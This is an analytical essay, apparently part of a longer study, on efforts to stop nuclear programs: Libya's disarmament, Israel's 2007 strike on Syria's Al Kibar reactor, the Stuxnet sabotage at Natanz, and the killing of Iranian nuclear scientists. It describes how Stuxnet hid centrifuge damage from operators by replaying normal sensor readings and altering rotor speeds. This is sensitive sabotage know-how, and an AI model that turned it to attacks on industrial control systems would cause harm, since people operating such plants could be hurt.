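Libya gave up its weapons programs nine months after the invasion. Its envoys had approached British intelligence in March 2003, just before the war began. In October Western governments diverted the *BBC China*, a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya from A. Q. Khan's network. On 19 December, six days after American soldiers captured Hussein, Muammar Gaddafi's government announced that it would dismantle its nuclear and chemical weapons programs. American aircraft began taking away nuclear equipment and documents the following month.

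Bush administration officials credited the invasion with Libya's decision to give up its weapons programs, and the timing makes some influence likely. But Martin Indyk, a former Clinton official who had taken part in secret talks with Libya, wrote in 2004 that the Libyans had offered in 1999 to surrender those programs. Gaddafi had wanted for years to escape sanctions, and his engineers were still far from a bomb. The invasion may have led him to accept a bargain he already wanted sooner than he otherwise would have. The bargain also left him in power, which Bush's ultimatum had not offered Hussein.

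North Korea, also in Bush's "axis of evil", expelled IAEA inspectors in December 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, before the invasion. In April its foreign ministry said the war had shown that disarming through inspections invites an attack, and that only a powerful military deterrent can prevent one. The statement was self-serving, since North Korea had been working on nuclear weapons for years and could already threaten Seoul with artillery.

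The two countries reacted in opposite ways, each for reasons older than the war, so their cases cannot show whether invading one outlaw state frightens others into disarming. But outlaw states could all see that the United States had invaded a country with no active nuclear program and was negotiating with North Korea, which was much closer to a bomb. Libya's example became less attractive in 2011, when NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Gaddafi and the rebels killed him. A few days after the bombing began that March, North Korea's foreign ministry described the 2003 disarmament deal as a trick to make Libya easier to invade.

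## The bombing of Syria's Al Kibar reactor, 2007

In the spring of 2007, Israel gave the United States photographs of a nuclear reactor that Syria was secretly building in its eastern desert. The evidence was far better than anything American officials had on Iraq in 2003, but President Bush declined to bomb the site. Israel bombed it on 6 September, and for seven months none of the three governments would say publicly that the building had been a reactor. Few governments protested, even after they learned what Israel had destroyed.

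### The reactor and the North Korean connection

American analysts had known since 2001 that people from North Korea's nuclear program were dealing with senior Syrian officials. In 2005 they heard of a joint project somewhere in the province of Deir al-Zor. Satellite images then showed a large building near the Euphrates, at a place the analysts called Al Kibar, but nothing on the outside marked it as a reactor. Makovsky (2012) reports in *The Silent Strike* that in early March 2007 agents of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, entered the Vienna home of Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission, who was in town for an IAEA meeting. They copied top-secret information from his computer and left within the hour.

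The Americans soon had dozens of photographs taken in and around the building. Analysts compared them with satellite images and found that the doors, windows and ducts matched. Intelligence officials explained the findings to reporters a year later, in *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008). The pictures showed a steel-lined concrete vessel and rows of vertical tubes for fuel and control rods, much like those in North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. This type of reactor uses graphite to slow its neutrons and gas to carry away heat. It runs on natural uranium, so it needs no enrichment plant, and it makes plutonium efficiently. The Syrian building had no power lines, and workers had added thin walls and a false roof that disguised its shape.

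The case for North Korean help was partly circumstantial. No country except North Korea had built a reactor of this type in 35 years. Senior staff from Yongbyon had visited Syria several times before construction began in 2001, and cargo from North Korea had probably reached the site in 2006. A photograph taken in Syria showed the manager of Yongbyon's fuel plant beside the head of the Syrian Atomic Energy Commission. A reporter objected that the design came from Calder Hall, an old British reactor, and had been available for decades. The officials conceded that at the time of the raid they had only medium confidence that North Koreans were helping to build the reactor itself. Their confidence grew afterward, when North Korean advisers apparently helped Syria assess the damage. They thought North Korea had helped for cash.

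### High confidence in a reactor, low confidence in a weapons program

CIA director Michael Hayden told Bush that he had high confidence the building was a reactor but low confidence that it was part of a weapons program. The low confidence reflected a lack of direct evidence, since analysts had found no plant for making the reactor's fuel or for separating plutonium from it afterward. They still believed the reactor was for weapons, because they could think of no other use for it. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Revisiting Bush’s Decision on Al Kibar* (2011), Hayden later told others that he had stressed the low confidence to discourage a preemptive strike.

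Vice President Dick Cheney argued for an American attack and, by Woodward's account, was the only one who did. *The Right Call on the Syrian Threat* (Abrams, Cohen and Edelman, 2011), by three former officials who took part in the deliberations, called that account "revisionist and misleading" and defended Cheney's position. Bush wrote in his memoir that bombing a sovereign country without warning or an "announced justification" would bring severe blowback (GPS Daily, *Bush says resisted Israeli pressure to bomb Syria site*). His advisers considered a covert raid but thought a team could not slip in and out with enough explosives. Bush chose to expose the reactor publicly and press Syria to give it up under threat of military force.

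Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, had asked Bush to destroy the reactor. Bush replied that he could not "justify an attack on a sovereign nation" unless his intelligence agencies said it was a weapons program. TradeArabia's *Bush 'considered attack on Syrian facility'* quotes Olmert's answer: "Your strategy is very disturbing to me." As in 1981, Israel worried about running out of time. Once Syria loaded the fuel, according to the Hudson Institute, bombing could have sent radioactive material down the Euphrates into Iraq. American officials thought the reactor might be weeks or months from starting.

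Bush asked for more evidence than usual against Syria, even though it fitted most of his 2002 strategy's description of a rogue state and was breaking its safeguards agreement. This suggests that the outlaw label does not reliably lower the standard of proof. He most likely wanted more evidence because of the Iraq war. The Brookings Institution's *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor* (2013) argues that his administration's misuse of intelligence before that war left him constrained by agencies unwilling to support another major operation on intelligence alone.

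Jeffrey Lewis, the nonproliferation scholar who runs Arms Control Wonk, could not see why the missing plants had reassured anyone, since the CIA might not have known where they were. The IAEA bore out his concern in 2026, when it confirmed that Syria had built a fuel plant and had planned reprocessing at another location. American officials had given weight to the failure to find certain plants in Syria, although no inspector was looking for them. They had made the opposite mistake in Iraq, where they discounted the inspectors' failure to find weapons. Bush's policy is easier to defend than this reasoning, because he needed evidence that would persuade other governments as well as himself, and he did not propose to leave the reactor alone.

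### The raid and seven months of silence

Eight Israeli aircraft dropped 17 tons of bombs on the building early on 6 September. The Jerusalem Post's *'New Yorker' reveals details of Syria reactor strike* gives Makovsky's estimate that the strike killed between ten and three dozen workers. Olmert then asked Turkey's prime minister, Recep Tayyip Erdogan, to explain the attack privately to Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad. The American official who briefed reporters in 2008 denied that Washington had given a green light, saying that "none was asked for, none was given."

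Israel imposed military censorship on its press. Syria complained to the United Nations within days that Israeli aircraft had entered its airspace and dropped munitions, but it reported no casualties or damage and did not ask the Security Council to meet. Weeks later it said the target had been a military building under construction. The United States said nothing publicly about a reactor, although it briefed 22 members of Congress that autumn.

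The silence was meant to prevent a war. American officials feared that if the facts came out, Assad would feel great pressure to retaliate. As long as Israel did not boast, he could treat the raid as a minor intrusion. He also could not easily denounce the destruction of a reactor he said did not exist. He did not retaliate, though he might have held back anyway because Israel's forces were much stronger than his.

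By staying silent, Israel also avoided having to justify the raid. Article 51 of the UN Charter requires a state that uses force in self-defense to report it to the Security Council immediately. Begin had claimed self-defense in 1981, and the Council had considered and rejected the claim. Self-defense would have been similarly hard to argue for the Syrian raid, because a bomb was still years away and Syria was not about to attack. Israel admitted on 2 October 2007 that it had struck something in Syria, but it officially acknowledged bombing a suspected reactor only in March 2018, according to WGBH's *Israel acknowledges having bombed a suspected Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007* (2018). It thus escaped having to claim a general right to bomb hidden reactors, which other governments would have had to accept or reject.

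The Bush administration went public on 24 April 2008, when it judged that the risk of war had receded. It hoped that disclosure would strengthen its position in talks with North Korea and rally other countries against Iran's uranium enrichment. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) accused "the Syrian regime" of supporting terrorism, destabilizing Lebanon and repressing its own people. The official at the briefing said that the world's "most dangerous regimes" must not acquire its most dangerous weapons. This familiar language about rogue states came seven months after the attack, too late to prepare the public for the raid, though it could still help excuse it.

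Neither Israel nor the United States had told the IAEA about the reactor, which put the agency's inspectors at a disadvantage. They were not yet looking when Syria blew up the rest of the building on 10 October 2007, and Syria had covered the site with earth by the end of the month.

### The IAEA's inquiry and the vote of June 2011

IAEA inspectors visited the site once, in June 2008. Their soil samples contained graphite, stainless steel and particles of processed natural uranium. Syria said the uranium had come from the Israeli missiles, but the agency thought this unlikely, given the particles' shape and distribution across the site. Syria refused further access and offered no documents, arguing that its safeguards agreement did not cover military sites, though the agreement contains no such exemption.

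The inspectors worked largely from images and the remains of the plumbing. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) describes pipes that had carried river water to the building and back, with enough capacity to cool a reactor producing 25 megawatts of heat. Syria said the building was for missiles, but a missile building would not have needed these pipes. Syria also said the pumps served a water treatment plant five kilometers away, although it had connected them to that plant only after the bombing. On 24 May 2011, the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. It also regretted that nobody had informed it in time and that Israel had used force before the agency could establish the facts.

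On 9 June the agency's Board of Governors found Syria in noncompliance and referred the case to the Security Council. Seventeen members voted in favor, six against and eleven abstained, and Mongolia was absent. Crail's *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN* lists the opponents as China, Russia, Azerbaijan, Ecuador, Pakistan and Venezuela. Some of the abstaining governments thought "very likely" was too weak a basis for a referral. Some members were also wary of the timing, because European governments were then trying to get the Council to condemn Assad's violent suppression of protests.

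Russia argued that the site "no longer exists and therefore poses no threat to international peace and security". A diplomat from an abstaining country likewise said that if there had been a threat, the Israelis had destroyed it. The Council took no action. The raid had thus weakened the case for enforcing the rules by helping to destroy the evidence and by removing the danger. But the IAEA had not discovered the reactor on its own, and Syria might have refused an inspection even while the building stood. A refusal would at least have given Bush the public case he wanted.

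### What inspectors found after Assad

Assad's government let IAEA inspectors take samples at three related locations in 2024. Rebels overthrew Assad that December, and the new president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, promised unrestricted access in June 2025. According to the Arms Control Association (2025), the agency announced that September that it had found many processed uranium particles at one of the three locations. Some were consistent with turning uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide, a step toward making fuel.

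On 17 July 2026 Syria wrote to the IAEA about a site unknown to its inspectors. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, visited in August, according to Davenport's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (2026). His team had to tear down walls and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the material. They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 of them already in fuel rods, according to Murphy's *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (2026). Meanwhile, workers excavating Al Kibar uncovered cooling equipment consistent with a reactor. Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) adds that the agency linked another location to "planned reprocessing activities", which would have supplied the step that analysts could not find in 2007.

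Grossi said on 7 September that the reactor's design was "very efficient" at producing material for nuclear weapons. He added that "intentions cannot be judged" (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*). The agency has not announced any evidence of a bomb design or a team working on one. But fuel, a suitable reactor and a plan for reprocessing together make a peaceful explanation very hard to believe. On 9 September, the Board unanimously ended the investigation. The uranium will stay in Syria, monitored by IAEA cameras.

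Al Kibar is a better case for bombing than Osirak was. The reactor was well suited to making plutonium, nobody was inspecting it, and no one has found evidence that Syria built another. Islamic State fighters overran the area in 2014, and a surviving reactor could have fallen into their hands. But the raid left the fuel untouched, and the uranium stayed hidden outside international control for almost nineteen years, including a long civil war. The war and Syria's dependence on North Korea may also explain why it did not rebuild.

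### Why the world condemned one raid and not the other

The Security Council condemned Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's reactor within two weeks, and the IAEA condemned it even sooner. After the 2007 raid, Iran, Russia and North Korea criticized Israel, but most Arab governments said little. Secrecy explains much of the muted response at first, since governments did not know what Israel had bombed. But when the Security Council discussed nonproliferation the day after the American briefing in April 2008, secrecy was no longer the reason, and still nobody mentioned the raid. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said he was horrified by how little protest there had been.

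Syria had few allies to defend it. Many Lebanese and Western officials suspected it of involvement in the 2005 murder of Lebanon's former prime minister, Rafik Hariri, and its alliance with Iran had alienated Saudi Arabia. But Syria never really tested its support, because it did not campaign for a condemnation of the strike as Iraq had in 1981. A campaign might have failed anyway, since Iran's protests about the Iraqi attacks on Bushehr had brought almost no response.

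The reactor's undeclared status probably mattered most after the facts became public. Osirak had been under safeguards, so even governments that disliked Iraq could condemn the raid as an attack on the inspection system. Syria had deceived that system, so defending Syria would have meant defending the deception. Few governments had a motive to do that, and Syria could not claim a right to a reactor it still denied having built.

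There is less evidence that governments had come to accept preventive force. Most of the Security Council had declined to endorse the invasion of Iraq only four years earlier, and Bush doubted that he could justify a strike on Syria. American officials said in 2008 that they "understand the Israeli action", a warmer response than Reagan's administration gave in 1981, but in 2011 the IAEA still expressed regret over the use of force. Iran's delegation to the IAEA was still pressing for a condemnation of Israel on 9 September 2026, the day the agency's Board of Governors closed the Syrian case (*Iran Statement at IAEA BoG*, 2026).

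## Stuxnet and the sabotage of Iran's centrifuges

By late 2007, within months of Israel's raid on Syria's reactor, the malicious software now called Stuxnet was apparently at work in Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It strained the plant's centrifuges until they broke, while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong. Unlike the Syrian raid, where secrecy hid the reason for the attack, this attack was itself hidden, and nobody outside the operation is known to have noticed it for more than two years.

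### How the malware broke centrifuges

Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the lighter isotope that sustains a chain reaction. A gas centrifuge concentrates it by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in a tall, thin rotor. The heavier molecules move toward the wall, so the gas near the center becomes slightly richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so Iran connected 164 in a cascade of 15 stages and ran many cascades side by side. They produced reactor-grade uranium at about 3.5 percent, which further enrichment could raise to the 90 percent suitable for a bomb.

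Iran's IR-1 centrifuge was an old European design that A. Q. Khan had stolen, and it broke often. Ralph Langner, a German control-systems specialist, explains in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) that Iran coped by building machines faster than it lost them. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, valves isolated it and the rest of the cascade kept running. If too many machines in one stage were isolated, the gas pressure rose, and another valve released the excess.

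The earlier version of Stuxnet used this protection system to damage the centrifuges. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and played them to the control room in a loop while it closed valves at both ends of the cascade, so gas flowed in but could not get out. It also altered the pressure sensors so that the relief valves stayed shut. The extra pressure strained the rotors. The attackers stopped each run before the gas could solidify and wreck hundreds of machines at once, which would have exposed the sabotage.

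In 2009 the attackers switched to a cruder method, changing the rotors' speed. An IR-1 normally turns at 63,000 revolutions per minute. Stuxnet set the speed to 84,600 for fifteen minutes, close to the limit the aluminum can withstand. About a month later it slowed the rotors almost to a stop and brought them back up, which took them through speeds at which they vibrate and can crack. This version suspended the normal control program, so the speed readings stopped updating and any screen would have kept showing the last normal value. Many accounts wrongly say that it replayed recorded signals. Langner thinks that workers in the hall could have heard the change in speed if they had taken off their ear protection.

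### Discovery and attribution

The control system at Natanz had no internet connection, so someone had to carry the malware inside. The 2009 version made this easier by copying itself across local networks and USB sticks, using previously unknown flaws in Windows and stolen digital certificates. Those features also made it easier to notice. The journalist Kim Zetter reported in *Wired* in 2011 that the discovery began with a customer's computer in Iran that kept restarting. VirusBlokAda, a little-known Belarusian antivirus company, examined the machine and announced its find on 12 July 2010. Stuxnet eventually infected about 100,000 computers worldwide.

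Langner and researchers at the American company Symantec worked out the target from the code. Stuxnet searched for particular frequency converters, the power supplies that set a motor's speed. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) reports that after one attack Stuxnet returned them to 1,064 hertz, the nominal frequency of the IR-1 centrifuge. If Natanz was the target, the attackers knew more about its equipment than the IAEA did, because Iran had never told the agency which converters it used there.

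The code did not identify its makers. Langner reasoned that they must have tested it on working centrifuges filled with uranium gas, which criminals and terrorists could not have done. In January 2011 The New York Times reported that Israel had run such tests at its Dimona nuclear site. In June 2012 Times reporter David Sanger, relying on unnamed officials, described a joint American and Israeli operation called Olympic Games, begun in 2006 under President Bush and expanded by President Obama.

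Neither government confirmed the report, and the international lawyer Marco Roscini (2014), in *Cyber Operations as Nuclear Counterproliferation Measures*, called the evidence "at best circumstantial". That judgment gives too little weight to Sanger's sources, who Langner estimates were perhaps five to ten senior officials. But they may have been wrong about details. They said a programming error had let the worm escape from Natanz through an engineer's computer. Langner argues that an infected controller held only the attack code, not the code that spreads the worm, and that contractors probably carried the worm to their other clients. American and Israeli responsibility is well supported, but the officials' account of how well the attack worked is less reliable because they were proud of it.

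### Centrifuges lost and uranium produced

In November 2010 President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that foreign software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges". The IAEA inspectors' regular reports on the plant's cascades and uranium are better evidence. Albright and colleagues used them to estimate that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, after the number installed peaked at 8,692 in November 2009. Up to 10 percent of IR-1s broke in an ordinary year, so 1,000 was not far above normal annual losses, but Iran seems to have lost them within a few months. The damage was concentrated in one module of 18 cascades. Twelve of these were enriching uranium in June 2009 and only six in November, and by the end of January 2010 Iran had disconnected eleven.

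Yet the plant's output rose. In *The Pleasures of Self-Deception*, Jones (2011) calculated monthly production from the IAEA's figures. The table shows this alongside the number of cascades in use, taken from Jones and from Albright and colleagues.

| Period | Enriched uranium per month (kg) | Cascades enriching, at the count nearest the period's end |
|---|---|---|
| February–May 2009 | 53 | 30 |
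| June–July 2009 | 57 | 28 |
| August–October 2009 | 57 | 24 |
| Late November 2009–January 2010 | 78 | 23 |
| February–April 2010 | 81 | 24 |
| May–early August 2010 | 80 | 23 |
| August–October 2010 | 91 | 29 |

Each of Iran's working centrifuges was producing about 75 percent more than in 2009. The Cato Institute calculates that Iran's stockpile grew almost tenfold between 2008 and 2013.

### Why estimates of the delay range from nothing to two years

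Stuxnet probably broke the 1,000 centrifuges, but this is not certain. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the converters the code targeted, and they considered whether Iran had built a bad batch of centrifuges. However, a bad batch would not explain why the machines ran for months before failing, and the head of Iran's atomic agency dated the cyberattack to about the right time. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, is more doubtful, calls the evidence "circumstantial and inconclusive", and suggests that the attack may even have been "of net benefit to Tehran".

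Most of the disagreement is about what Iran would have produced without the attack. Jones began with the 20 to 23 percent drop in working cascades, which lasted about 18 months. If output had fallen in proportion, Iran would have lost about four months' production. Since output rose instead, he concluded that there had been no delay.

That conclusion goes too far, because Iran might otherwise have produced even more. If it had kept 30 cascades running at the efficiency it reached in 2010, it would have made about 102 kilograms a month instead of 80. Between late November 2009 and early August 2010, the shortfall comes to nearly 190 kilograms, a little over two months' production. If Iran had also run every installed centrifuge, some 53 cascades, the shortfall would be more than ten months' production. But one module had never been ready to enrich uranium, even before the breakage, so the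 larger figure probably includes losses that Stuxnet didn't cause.

Langner estimated a setback of two years, and American officials claimed 18 months to two years, according to *Stuxnet*, an article in Inquiries Journal. These figures are hard to derive from the production data and make more sense as guesses about how much faster the plant would have grown without Stuxnet. In a February 2011 update reported by Dawn, Albright and colleagues found that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion but did not "even delay the continued buildup" of enriched uranium. According to the Iran Times, they thought the lost machines mattered because Iran might have materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1s in all, but Iran had installed about 18,000 by late 2013.

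Delaying enrichment also does not necessarily delay a bomb. By Jones's estimate, Iran passed the 1,900 kilograms it would need to make one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium in August 2010, but it did not try to make it. The evidence best fits a delay of some months in the plant's growth and little or no delay in the date when Iran could have built a first weapon.

Langner doubts that the attackers wanted much more. Iran had about 5,000 idle centrifuges to replace the 4,000 running in mid-2010, so he thinks destroying every working machine would not have set Iran back more than two years either. A slow series of unexplained failures could also make engineers doubt their own competence.

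### The limits of the weapon and the time it bought

The political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in a 2013 article, *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare*, that Stuxnet slightly increased the advantage of strong states over a weaker one, because the attack took years of reconnaissance and the resources of powerful intelligence agencies. Many commentators had instead seen it as the start of an age in which weak states and small groups could cripple strong ones by computer. In Lindsay and Kello's *A Cyber Disagreement*, a published exchange from 2014, Lindsay cites a report that the Bush administration authorized $300 million for covert projects against Iran's program, not counting what the agencies already had. He also argues that stealth limited the damage, because the attackers depended on secrecy "to accomplish anything at all" and so could not do anything dramatic enough to expose themselves.

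Langner accepts that the attack on Natanz required a state's resources but thinks later attackers will not need them, because power stations and chemical plants use standard equipment and Stuxnet showed how to manipulate it. He may be right about the danger to such plants. Lindsay's argument still holds for secret, guarded and unusual sites, which are the kind a government needs to reach to stop a nuclear program.

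Stuxnet's defenders reply that it was meant to gain time. A chapter published by the Carnegie Endowment suggests that it "may have dissuaded the Israelis" from bombing Iran as they had bombed Osirak, and so left time for the nuclear agreement of 2015. Any such effect depended on how much delay Israeli leaders believed Stuxnet had caused, which may have been more than the actual delay. Around the start of 2011, Israeli officials were saying that Iran was still years from a bomb. Jones called such statements self-deception, but a government that believed them had less reason to attack at once.

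The Cato Institute doubts that Stuxnet produced any diplomatic gain. Iran had offered concessions in 2003, when it had 164 working centrifuges, and it agreed in 2010 to send uranium abroad before anyone had identified Stuxnet. Afterward it expanded enrichment and retaliated with cyberattacks on American banks and the Saudi oil company Aramco. This is good evidence that sabotage did not make Iran more willing to bargain, though it does not rule out an effect on Israel.

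Sabotage at Natanz resumed after the United States left the agreement in 2018. In April 2021 the plant suddenly lost power. Albright told The Intercept (2021) that the aim was probably to destroy centrifuges, which can shake themselves apart unless operators slow them gradually. Two days later Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, much closer to weapons grade than before.

### Whether malware can be a use of force

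Whether Stuxnet was a use of force under the UN Charter depends more on the damage it did than on the means. In 2009 a NATO-affiliated center in Estonia asked a group of international lawyers to work out how existing law applies to cyber operations. Their *Tallinn Manual*, published in 2013, treats a cyber operation as a use of force when its "scale and effects" match those of a non-cyber operation that would count as one. Michael Schmitt, who directed the project, told The Washington Times (2013) that the experts all agreed Stuxnet was an act of force. They disagreed about whether it was also an "armed attack", which would have entitled Iran to defend itself by force.

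Most states and the International Court of Justice reserve the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force. But the United States holds that every use of force is an armed attack, as Schmitt notes in the Lieber Institute's *The Evolution of Cyber Jus ad Bellum Thresholds*. Under the US view, Stuxnet therefore gave Iran a right of self-defense, provided force was necessary to stop further attacks.

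Roscini found no valid legal defense for the operation. Enriching uranium is not an armed attack, so the attackers could not claim self-defense. The Security Council had ordered Iran to stop enriching but had not authorized force. International law also lets an injured state answer one breach of the law with another, called a countermeasure, but countermeasures may not involve force. Roscini doubted that Iran's breaches had legally injured the United States, and doubted even more that they had injured Israel, which had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

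Iran did not claim that Stuxnet was an armed attack. Its foreign minister told the United Nations in September 2012 that the country had suffered "nuclear terrorism" and a grave violation of the Charter, but he avoided the terms that would have invoked self-defense. Iran never explained why. It had been saying that the damage was slight, and a claim of armed attack would have required it to say the damage was serious. It would also have had to prove who was responsible, and then either retaliate or look weak.

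Other governments said little. One legal scholar took their silence as a sign that cyber powers wanted a higher threshold for cyberattacks than for bombing, so that they would have room to use cyberattacks themselves. Roscini objects that states cannot accept a legal claim nobody has made, and neither suspected attacker had admitted the operation, let alone defended it. He adds that several of Iran's neighbors were probably glad that its nuclear program was delayed.

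### Force without a public case

The planners of Stuxnet had to persuade only a few leaders, their intelligence agencies and whoever approved the secret budgets, so they did not need to call Iran an outlaw in public. The operation does not seem to have depended on that language. Bush had put Iran in his "axis of evil", but Obama expanded the sabotage even though he came to office offering to talk to Iran's leaders. Years of describing Iran as a rogue state may have influenced officials in both administrations, but Begin's government had shown in 1981 that hostility alone can be enough to motivate an attack.

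The outlaw label could have helped more after the operation became public. Langner describes Sanger's sources as "eager to boast", which suggests that they expected little outrage at home. But there was also an argument based on claims about Iran's conduct that outsiders could check. Albright and colleagues saw the appeal of attacking a plant that Iran had built with illegally obtained equipment and was running in defiance of the Security Council.

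Covert sabotage, like Israel's silence after the Syrian raid, avoids outside scrutiny, which is part of its appeal in later proposals to sabotage AI projects. Nobody outside the operation asked Stuxnet's planners for evidence, a legal basis or a way to end the attack, and Langner found that they had no means of removing the code from infected controllers. Companies outside Iran had to remove Stuxnet from their own systems, and their governments may never have heard of it.

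This freedom lasted only while the damage could pass for bad engineering. Bombing Natanz would have required a public explanation. The killings of Iranian nuclear scientists in the same years fell between these extremes, because governments could deny responsibility but nobody could mistake the killings for mechanical failure.

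## The killing of Iranian nuclear scientists

Attackers in Tehran began killing people connected with Iran's nuclear program while the country was still replacing the centrifuges that Stuxnet had broken. They killed four between January 2010 and January 2012. A fifth, the program's best-known figure, died in an ambush in November 2020. Israel did not claim these attacks when they happened. In June 2025, Israel killed at least 14 scientists in twelve days and began publishing their names on the second day.

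| Date | Person | Work | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2010 | Masoud Ali-Mohammadi | Particle physicist, University of Tehran | Bomb on a parked motorcycle killed him |
| November 2010 | Majid Shahriari | Nuclear engineer, specialist in neutron transport | Bomb on his car killed him |
| November 2010 | Fereydoon Abbasi | Nuclear physicist | Bomb on his car wounded him |
| July 2011 | Darioush Rezaeinejad | Electrical engineer at a national security research center | Gunmen on motorcycles shot him dead |
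| January 2012 | Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan | Commercial deputy at the Natanz enrichment plant | Bomb on his car killed him |
| November 2020 | Mohsen Fakhrizadeh | Leader of Iran's nuclear weapons project | Remote-controlled machine gun killed him |

Iran blamed Israel and the United States for the first four deaths. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton denied any American role, while Israel neither confirmed nor denied involvement. Western intelligence sources told reporters that Israel was responsible. *Science Under the Gun* (Garren, 2016) cites news reports that Israel financed and trained members of the Mujahideen-e-Khalq, an exiled Iranian opposition group, to carry out the attacks. The confessions broadcast on Iranian television are weaker evidence. Western officials reportedly thought one was genuine, but another suspect later told the BBC that he had confessed under torture. The campaign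 reportedly ended in 2013 because the United States, which was negotiating with Iran, pressed Israel to stop. Few outside observers doubt that Israel also killed Fakhrizadeh.

On the night of 12–13 June 2025, at the start of its air campaign, Israel killed nine senior scientists in their homes at almost the same moment, so that none could warn the others. Padovan reports in *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?* that Israeli intelligence had chosen its targets by November 2024. In a statement the next day, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2025) called the nine "significant knowledge centers".

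Its list later grew to eleven. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* found that all eleven had worked for SPND, the military research organization that succeeded Iran's original bomb project. The institute, which David Albright heads, could not link eight other people named in the Iranian press to SPND or the original project, though there is little public information about them. One of the eight had done some work relevant to nuclear weapons codes, and another's antenna research had military uses. The eight also included the wife of a scientist on the list and an AI expert who may have died only because of an explosion in the building next door.

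Israel killed more scientists in the war that began in February 2026. DefenseMirror's *Israel Killed Two Iranian Nuclear Scientists in Past Days* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu announced one death on 12 March and two more later that month. Hossein Zaki Dizaji, a nuclear engineer at Imam Hossein University, died in an airstrike on Tehran on 25 March. *Mystery surrounds the death in France of Iran's 'AI pionener'* (Ben Ari, 2026) reports that Iranian state media have also accused the Mossad of killing an AI researcher, Ali Ehsanian, in Nice. The accusation remains unproven, and the circumstances of his death were not public at the time of the report.

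### Earlier campaigns

In 1944 American intelligence sent Moe Berg, a former baseball player, to hear the German physicist Werner Heisenberg lecture in Zurich. Berg was to shoot Heisenberg if the lecture suggested Germany was close to a bomb, but he decided not to. In the early 1960s the Mossad sent letter bombs to German engineers building rockets for Egypt. Besides the three murders around the time of the Osirak affair, the Mossad allegedly bombed the home and the firm of Mario Fiorelli, an Italian engineer, in 1980 as a warning to Europeans working for Iraq.

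Egypt and Iraq depended partly on foreign specialists, who could take other jobs if they were frightened. West Germany lured many of Egypt's rocket engineers home with offers of work. Iran had trained most of its own specialists, who could not leave as easily.

### Knowledge as a bottleneck

The case for killing scientists starts from the fact that nobody can build a nuclear weapon from written instructions alone. Engineers also need tacit knowledge, the judgment that comes from having done the work and seen it fail. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that weapons design depends so heavily on tacit knowledge that nuclear weapons could in effect be uninvented if a whole generation of designers stopped work and trained no successors. Agahi (2026), in *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?*, stresses that nobody can dismantle knowledge as they would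 a centrifuge, but also notes that scientists cannot always pass on their experience through instructions. That is why their deaths might matter.

The theory applies much better to bomb design than to uranium enrichment, which employs thousands of people. Of the eleven scientists on the IDF's list, six knew about explosives or how to detonate them at many points at once, as an implosion bomb requires. Four were experts in neutron initiators, which start the chain reaction. At least nine had worked on the Amad Plan, the organized bomb project that Iran shut down in 2003. The institute thinks that, because of secrecy, only a few people fully understood how the parts fitted together. Israel also bombed a building that apparently held a copy of the project's archive, threatened other scientists on social media and offered rewards to informants. The institute therefore expects Iran to take far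 longer to recover than it did after the earlier killings.

It is much less certain whether the scientists had passed on what they knew before they died. Records of Amad Plan meetings, which the Mossad stole from Tehran in 2018, show two of the later victims, Ali-Mohammadi and the physicist Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi, urging colleagues in 2003 to document all their past work. Tehranchi went on to supervise dozens of theses. In April 2025, two months before an Israeli strike killed him, Abbasi said that Iran's nuclear knowledge was spread among universities and research centers all over the country. He had a reason to say so, since it made an attack look pointless. A student who learned neutron physics from Abbasi did not necessarily learn to build an initiator, but would start well ahead of where Abbasi had started.

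### What happened after each wave

William Tobey, a former American nonproliferation official, was an early skeptic. In *Nuclear scientists as assassination targets*, Tobey (2012) judged the gains "modest at best." He argued that killings might delay a program and would give the attacker some deniability (which Israel gave up in 2025), but that they would also risk retaliation, hurt the prospects for diplomacy and make international inspectors' work harder. A government that suspects inspectors of passing names to assassins has good reason to keep its scientists away from them.

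The political scientists Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark have gathered nearly 100 cases since 1944 in which states captured, threatened, injured or killed weapons scientists. In Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*, they conclude that such attacks may delay a program but are unlikely to destroy it, and could increase a country's desire for the bomb. The effect of these attacks is hard to estimate firmly because governments presumably attack the programs that worry them most, which may also be the hardest to stop. In a talk at the Notre Dame International Security Center, Whitlark put the number of killings at 48 and remarked that this "isn't many" if the strategy works.

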